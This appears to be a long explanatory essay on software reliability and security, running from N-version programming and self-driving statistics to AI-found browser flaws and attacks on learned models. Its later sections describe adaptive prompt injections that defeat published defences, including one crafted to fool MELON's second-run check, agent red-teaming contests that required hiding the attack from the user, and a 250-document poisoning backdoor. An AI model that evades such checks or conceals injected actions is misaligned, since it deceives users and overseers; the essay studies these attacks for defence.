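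Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

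Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, that would have happened on only about 127 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, and the next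 program is more likely to fail on it too.

The experiment annoyed supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis, the lead author of the standard vocabulary of faults and failures, and three of his former students. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, written casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. The critics' main counterexample was a study of flight control software, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that it had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms,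 which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 other programs also rejected independence, and its team included one of the critics.

I find the reply convincing on independence, but the critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence about aircraft software. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs, and they never claimed that voting is useless. In their experiment, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and groups of three on 0.004%, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%.

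Testing cannot justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate that joint failures were hundreds of times rarer than they are. To rule out this error, they would have to observe the voting system for as long as they would have to observe a single program to show the same reliability, which voting was meant to avoid.

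### Using one language model to check another

N-version programming was always expensive, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions. Companies also use one model to check another's answers, which likewise assumes that errors are independent.

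*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, to measure how far the assumption of independent errors fails. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures.

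Suppose a bank asks two models the same question and sends any disagreement to a member of staff. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases in which both were wrong, the check would miss those cases. It would still catch nearly every case in which only one was wrong, so it is worth doing. But the bank cannot estimate how often errors will get past the check by measuring each model's error rate separately and multiplying the two.

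A related problem arises when one model grades another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies use models that are now more than a year old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for long tasks. A company that relies on a model as a checker should therefore measure how often both models fail together on its own work, with people marking a sample of the answers the checker passed.

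### The mileage of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the best public record of failures of any learned system, because crashes are easy to recognise and companies must report them to regulators. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

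Less serious events are far more common, so evidence about them comes sooner. With reported injuries at about 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since covered much more than that without a driver. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Waymo's data up to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, show a reduction of about 90% in these crashes.

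There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers on serious injuries in the places they drove. Waymo was studying its own product, which is a good reason for caution, but a journal published the method, Waymo publishes data on its crashes, and the difference is too large for ordinary errors in the benchmark to explain. Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable because many human drivers never report them, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

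The record up to September 2025 could not settle the same question about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would have been compatible with a rate as high as 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The record includes one death if we count every crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that counts human crashes regardless of fault has to include this one. With one death, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7.

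It is reasonable to expect cars with fewer serious crashes to have fewer fatal ones too. But that inference depends on the two kinds of crash being linked, and a driving system trained by machine learning might have rare failures unlike those that cause its ordinary crashes.

### When the record no longer applies

The rule of three assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The maker's logs contain no examples of this, since nobody regards maintenance as normal use. A new customer whose inputs occasionally include that combination, but otherwise match the logs, will see failures that the logs don't show.

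**Changed conditions** can make a program fail even when the inputs look the same. In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

This problem is worse for learned models. An engineer can search a program's source code for a maintenance mode, and can often see that a rule will work in a new city as it did in the old one. The engineer cannot read a model's weights in the same way to find which conditions matter. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, so they are weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

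Updates also weaken the inference. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no record. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes keep part of the old evidence by showing that a change to one module cannot affect another. They cannot show this when they retrain a learned model. Waymo's total mileage combines miles driven by many versions of its software. If only the latest ten million miles counted, even a record without deaths would be consistent with a death rate about 27 times the human average. Combining the miles from all versions is still sensible if the company tests each new version against the old one, but the argument then rests partly on trust in the company's process.

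**Counting trials and failures** is harder for language models than for cars. Ladkin and Littlewood note that an operating system remembers earlier inputs, so everything it receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one trial. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps its earlier steps in its context, which is why studies of agents' reliability usually repeat whole tasks. An agent that has processed a million messages over 1,000 tasks has completed only 1,000 trials, and if none failed, testers could conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of tasks. The rule also requires testers to notice every failure. A crash is hard to miss, but the recruiter in the earlier example may never learn that the model rejected the best candidate.

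**Attackers** choose their inputs, as in the case of the negative withdrawal, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers does not hold for them, even after 30 million requests without a failure. This applies to both programs and learned models.

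## Field records of security flaws in ordinary software

The list of vulnerabilities people have found in a product over the years is a more direct record of its security than a failure rate. If mature software eventually runs out of flaws, that list should stop growing.

How a good deal of money should be spent depends on how many flaws remain. Spring explains that if there are few, it makes sense to invest in finding and removing them. If there are many and always will be, it is better to pay for distributing repairs quickly and for systems that keep working when part of them fails. He cites two experts who, as he reads them, both held that good practice and sensible policy can make software secure enough for its purpose. Dan Geer, a security researcher, believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but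 unevenly spread, so that good practice could remove many of the easy ones.

### How long flaws survive

Edward Adams of IBM studied nine of the company's products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He found, as mentioned earlier, that about a third of faults each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Only about 2% of the faults caused a failure more than once in 50 years of running, and those accounted for most of the customers' trouble. IBM could learn about the rare faults only because it had so many customers. Across 5,000 machines, such a fault causes an error about once a year. Adams concluded that customers gained little by installing repairs for faults they had not yet met, since most customers never would meet them and each repair might introduce a new fault.

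That advice is sensible when only chance triggers faults. But an attacker can look for the rare faults that remain after years of use and exploit them without waiting 5,000 years for one to appear by chance.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied security flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care about security more than most. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been there since the first release they examined. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but the decline was slow. It took more than two and a half years for people to report half of the old flaws that came to light during the study.

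Ozment and Schechter's study could not count flaws that nobody had found. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an OpenAI security programme had found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel that year. The flaw must have entered the code in about 2003, during the period they studied, so it was probably in some of the releases they examined.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long security flaws lasted in several large open-source projects, counting only flaws that were eventually found. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a five-year-old flaw is about as likely to be found in the next month as one introduced yesterday. With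 an average lifetime of four years, that likelihood is about 2% a month.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

Developers keep changing mature software, which introduces new flaws as old ones are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that they add 20 vulnerabilities to a program every month, and that each existing one has a 10% chance per month of being found and fixed. The total settles at 200, where the 10% fixed each month equals the 20 added. If better tools raise the chance to 50%, the total settles at 40, not zero.

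The table follows the program from the month in which the better tools arrive.

| Month | Flaws at the start | Flaws found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Long run | 40 | 20 |

The developers fix 20 flaws a month before the change and eventually 20 a month after it, even though the program has become much safer. They therefore cannot tell from the monthly count whether 200 flaws remain or 40. The count falls from 100 to 25 because it is returning to the rate at which new flaws arrive, but the fall looks as if the program is running out of flaws.

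The example treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which is not what Adams saw. Suppose that two of the 20 new flaws each month are so obscure that even the better tools have only a 1% chance per month of finding each one. The number of obscure flaws in the program then builds up over many years to 200, while the number of other flaws settles at 36. Most of the remaining flaws are therefore ones that the tools are bad at finding.

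Releasing fewer new flaws helps as much as searching better for existing ones. If developers catch nine out of ten new flaws before release, only two a month get through. If these are the easy kind and each has a 50% chance of discovery, the number remaining settles at four.

### Closing off a whole class of flaw

The best evidence that the inflow of one kind of flaw can nearly stop comes from Google and concerns memory errors. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after freeing it ("use after free"). Attackers can often exploit these errors to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, largely because the compiler rejects code it cannot show to be safe.

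In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported that memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 a year to fewer than 50. Google's developers wrote most of their new code in memory-safe languages but did not rewrite the old code, whose flaws dwindled as people found them. In November 2025 Vander Stoep put the share below 20%. He also reported that about five million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, had produced one potential memory vulnerability, which Google caught before release, against roughly 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage because people have had longer to search the older code, but the extra time is very unlikely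 to account for a difference of thousands of times.

Rust does not prevent other classes of flaw. The withdrawal program that accepts minus 100 would also compile in Rust. Most existing software is still written in the older languages. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that the vast majority of Chromium is C++, and Google expects diminishing returns within a few years from the protections it can add to that code.

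A design change can also close off a whole class of flaws. Attackers used to escape from Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process that handles each web page, by tampering with the template objects that other JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, stopped repairing these flaws one at a time and froze the templates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI models later tried many times to escape this way, without success.

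### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Those searches produced the strongest current challenge to the idea that large systems always have flaws. In February 2026 Mozilla began using Anthropic's AI models to look for vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that "the defects are finite" and that it is at last becoming possible to find all of them.

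Software around the model points it at one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model can run the test and try again if it fails. Mozilla had experimented with earlier models, such as GPT-4, that only read the code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Requiring a working test removes most of the false alarms, but a file in which the model finds nothing may still contain bugs.

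One of the flaws was 20 years old and another was 15. A third, which fuzzing had missed for years, could be triggered by a very short web page that added more than 65,535 rows to a table, too many for a 16-bit number to count. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which usually means that visiting a web page could trigger them. It bases this rating on how the program crashes and does not normally build an attack to check. An attacker generally needs to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

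Mozilla's argument for optimism goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers have had the advantage because software is too large for its defenders to search completely, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed.
2. The flaws that automated tools missed were the valuable ones. An attacker could spend months of expert work on finding one, and the defenders could not afford to do the same everywhere.
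3. The new model finds every category of flaw that human experts find, at a much lower cost, so the defenders can now search everywhere.
4. The model has found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. People design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it, and it should therefore contain no flaws beyond human understanding.

The word "finite" adds little to the argument, because any program of finite length has a finite number of faults at any moment, as Firefox did in 2025. The important questions are whether people can find faults faster than they add new ones, and whether they could tell when they had finished. The third step is about categories of flaw, and a tool can find examples of every category while missing many flaws in each. Nor can anyone compare the model's findings with the flaws that both it and the experts have missed. Bobby Holley,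 Firefox's chief technology officer, was a little more careful in an interview quoted by Jacobs in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, saying that the tools cover the full space of such bugs "as far as we can tell".

Mozilla qualified the fourth step in a footnote. It warned that codebases may outgrow human comprehension as developers use more AI, and that the complexity of bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand critical software. The claim therefore depends on how people continue to write code, which makes it much more defensible than the headline.

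### What followed

Later searches found many more flaws in Firefox, which suggests that it was not close to running out of them in April. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to identify 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model found such flaws even after several generations of AI models had helped to harden the browser. His comment appeared in support of OpenAI's product launch, but the admission is awkward for Mozilla, which is some reason to believe it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that the model showed that 30 flaws Mozilla already knew about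 were more serious than people had thought.

Chrome's record is similar. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 together, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Earlier in the year, its AI tools found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years and would have let an attacker who had taken over a web page's process read files on the user's computer. The initial release notes listed fewer security fixes after Chrome 150, which had 433. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* counted 370 in the release current at the end of July, and Google (2026) listed 327 for Chrome 152 in August.

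This could be the start of the fall shown in the table above, as the tools run out of old flaws to find. Three releases are too few to tell, and the count also depends on how hard Google searched and how much time passed between releases. Even a steady decline wouldn't show whether the count would reach zero or level off at the rate at which developers add new flaws. A better model can also set off a new surge in discoveries, as GPT-6 Cyber may have done for Firefox.

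Changes in counting make Firefox's numbers even harder to compare. Vulnerabilities get public identifiers called CVEs. In April, Mozilla put all the flaws found by its own staff and tools into three CVEs, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, so a CVE count would have shown three entries for 316 bugs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory-safety bug of this kind. It also warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies do not have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

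Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 entries under the new method. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, a Turkish summary of Mozilla's security bulletin, attributes 102 of them to Mozilla's own staff, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers. Adding OpenAI's 41 to the 81 flaws credited to GPT-6 Cyber would probably count some flaws twice. Use-after-free errors, which Rust is meant to prevent, made up 97 of the 167 entries.

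It is fairer to compare the 102 entries from Mozilla's staff with the 316 bugs in April's three groups. In April, Firefox released a major version about every four weeks. It now releases one every two weeks, so the October figure of 102 corresponds to about 204 in four weeks. Discovery inside Mozilla may therefore have slowed by about a third, but it was still far above the 2025 level. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month from all sources that year, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

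The Firefox team's workload has not returned to normal either. The team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is optimistic that AI is advancing quickly enough for his engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them.

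None of this contradicts Mozilla, which wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. But it does show that a search that seemed to cover everything had missed a good number of serious flaws, or that developers had added them since. The dates on which the 81 flaws entered the code would show whether earlier searches missed most of them or developers added most of them later. Google's automated system for sorting bug reports already records when each bug first appeared, so Google could answer this for Chrome by publishing the dates.

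Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the open-source operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. Three days after the launch, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. The article also cites Google's finding that monthly disclosures across the industry more than doubled during 2026. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited rose similarly. A rise in disclosures can be good news, since people are finding flaws that already existed. The rise in exploitation is more worrying, though better detection of attacks may account for some of it.

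### Candidates that nobody has checked

Firefox has paid engineers to deal with the reports, and more than 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs. Most open-source projects have far fewer. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 281 of them and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports what had happened to them by 22 May 2026:

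| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed in that review | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed by the projects | 97 |

Outside reviewers had looked at about 8% of the candidates, and the projects had fixed 0.4%. Of the reviewed candidates, 91% were real vulnerabilities, but Echo, the security vendor that compiled the figures, cautions that those candidates were probably not a random sample. Applying the 91% rate to the unreviewed candidates would give about 19,000 more vulnerabilities, but this estimate is unreliable for the same reason.

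The model was much worse at judging severity. It rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, and only one of those ratings survived. In one case it described an attacker taking control of other customers' work on a shared system, but the maintainers rated the flaw as low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. The source code alone does not show who holds such passwords. A volunteer who worked through the reports in order of the model's severity ratings would often start with the wrong ones.

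In terms of the illustration, better tools have raised the probability that somebody finds a flaw much more than the probability that somebody fixes it. Only fixing flaws reduces the number that remain. A large number of known but unfixed flaws also has to be kept secret, and other people with a similar model can find the same flaws independently.

### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects a user only after the user's computer has installed it. With open-source software, the danger can rise before then, because an attacker can read the fix and work out what was wrong. Developers call this interval the patch gap. Google says that a fix in Chrome's public code typically takes weeks to reach most users through the normal release process. It releases serious fixes faster and is testing two security releases a week.

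Even then, Chrome applies an update only when it restarts. Google can triage a flaw and write, test and release a fix in one to two days, and it regards the wait for a restart as a significant part of the remaining risk. People keep their browsers open because they are in the middle of something. Google is working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs, and on macOS Chrome now restarts itself when no windows are open.

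AI also makes the gap more dangerous by reducing the work of turning a known flaw into an attack. Anthropic tested its own models on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview built a working attack in 72% of the 250 trials, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6. The test removed the sandbox and other protections that a real attacker would face.

Epoch AI, a research institute, ran a trial closer to real conditions. The French journalist Eric Thomas reports that it gave the Chinese model GLM 5.3 the information available when each of several Firefox versions came out, and asked it to build attacks. The researchers compromised six versions by combining flaws. One of the flaws was new to Mozilla, so the trial does not measure the danger from published fixes alone. Mozilla already withholds some of the tests that accompany a fix, because they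 can reveal how to trigger the flaw. On 29 October it announced that it also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, so that an attacker who deduces a flaw in one layer has fewer clues about the next.

### Flaws in code that AI writes

The same kind of model that finds flaws also writes new code, and some of that code contains new flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, 89 programming tasks in which a well-known type of vulnerability was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The security company Veracode ran a similar test on more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found a known type of flaw in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often, but it was not noticeably more secure.

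The testers chose tasks where a mistake was likely, and most code offers no such opportunity, so these percentages are not the rate of flaws in ordinary AI-written software. The testers also did not give the same tasks to people. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) compared 58 students who wrote a small program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exercise was small, the assistant was an early one, and the students still chose what to keep. All three studies predate the models that searched Firefox in 2026, so the current rate of flaws could be considerably lower.

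Developers can also have a model check new code before it goes into the product. Google does this for every change to Chrome, and says that the checks blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026. Google adopted the checks because scanning the whole codebase could not keep up with the pace of changes. A change that is harmless in itself can make old code elsewhere unsafe, as when a programmer removes a check that another module relied on.

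The volume of code matters as much as its quality. If AI lets developers write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the inflow in the illustration rises from 20 flaws a month to 100. Even with tools that find half of all flaws every month, the stock goes back to 200.

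## Experiments that attack learned models and their defences

Learned models lack the decades-long record of published flaws that exists for ordinary software, since few people would file a CVE for an error such as a misread stop sign. Most of the evidence about the security of these models comes from researchers who attack them on purpose.

This work began with image classifiers. An attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the model's loss, and changes the pixels accordingly. Many early defences only made the gradient hard to calculate, for example by rounding the pixel values or adding randomness. The model still had the same errors, and an attacker could find them by replacing the step that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences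 accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples the year before. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence.

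Adversarial training did better. In this approach, developers search for the most damaging changes to a model's inputs during training and teach the model to resist them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), training on attacks made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the search took place inside the training loop, and then only against the kind of change the search covered.

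### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known prompt injections and builds a filter that blocks 990 of them. An attacker can keep using one of the ten that get through, or reword a blocked one until it passes, so he may succeed much more often than the test's 1% failure rate. If the developer also used similar attacks to build the filter, the test partly measures how well the filter fits those attacks instead of how well it blocks new ones.

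Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured the size of this effect on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks all repeated the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Try them on the defended model and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising ones.
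4. Use the scores to improve the next proposals.

They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which work poorly on text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for better attacks. The third used a genetic algorithm, with a language model suggesting the mutations. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

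| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
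| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

On fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as few as 1%.

Attacks on MELON, a defence for AI agents, succeed more often when the attacker knows its design. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the data and not from the user. An attack designed without knowledge of the second run succeeded 76% of the time, because it sometimes happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker knew about the second run, it produced text that triggered the malicious action only in the first, and the success rate rose to 95%.

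These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The attackers also had a lot of computing power, and against the filters they could see a confidence score that a real product might hide. A company that uses one of these filters therefore cannot assume it will fail nine times in ten. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, although combining several did not stop the adaptive attacks.

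A successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but as with Herley's password, no number of failed attacks can prove that it is secure, because the attackers may not have been good enough. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attempts is probably below 0.05%. This estimate applies only to attempts of the same kind, and Willison warned that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

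### Two public competitions

In competitions, many people with different ideas attack the same models. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offered $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents break their rules in simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a follow-up competition in which all the attacks were hidden in outside material such as emails, web pages and code. In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer to its user also showed no sign of it.

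| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | about 3.4 | about 3.2 |

The second competition used different scenarios and made success harder by requiring concealment, so the last row does not show that models had stopped improving. In the first competition, attacks succeeded against all 22 models for every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

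In the second competition, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and capability, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge, and they attribute most of the variation in robustness to how each company trains its models.

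Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, usually worked on the others too. When retested, 44 of them succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks.

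Under the rules, the attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a stranger sending an email normally would not. But they had only one turn to cause it.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Language models have no full specification, so people can disagree about whether a given answer is a failure. Go leaves no room for such disagreement, because its rules determine who has won. If learned models failed under attack mainly because their goals were vague, a Go program should be safe.

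Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat this opponent. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn this strategy and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

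With the weakness known and the rules perfectly clear, it ought to have been easy to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three attempts:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. A newly trained opponent won 91% of its games against the result.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for several rounds. A new attacker then won 81%.
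- They replaced the type of neural network with a quite different one. An attacker won 78%.

Some of the retrained programs resisted the original attack, but they had not learned the general rule about surrounded rings, which a human player picks up after seeing it once or twice. The attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a program that never changed. A company can deny outsiders this advantage by limiting their requests and updating its model. Even so, the experiments show that a model can be very good at its job and still have bad failures for an attacker to find.

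### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by placing documents where its developers will collect them for training. People had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They added documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any of the four sizes produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the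 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text.

Anyone who can publish web pages can write 250 documents, though getting them into a particular company's training set is harder. The experiment used a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach, so it did not show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler one, such as inserting flaws into code. It also did not show that the backdoor would survive the further training that commercial models receive, and it did not include models as large as the leading commercial ones. It does show that adding more clean data is a poor defence by itself.

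### The rising cost of a jailbreak

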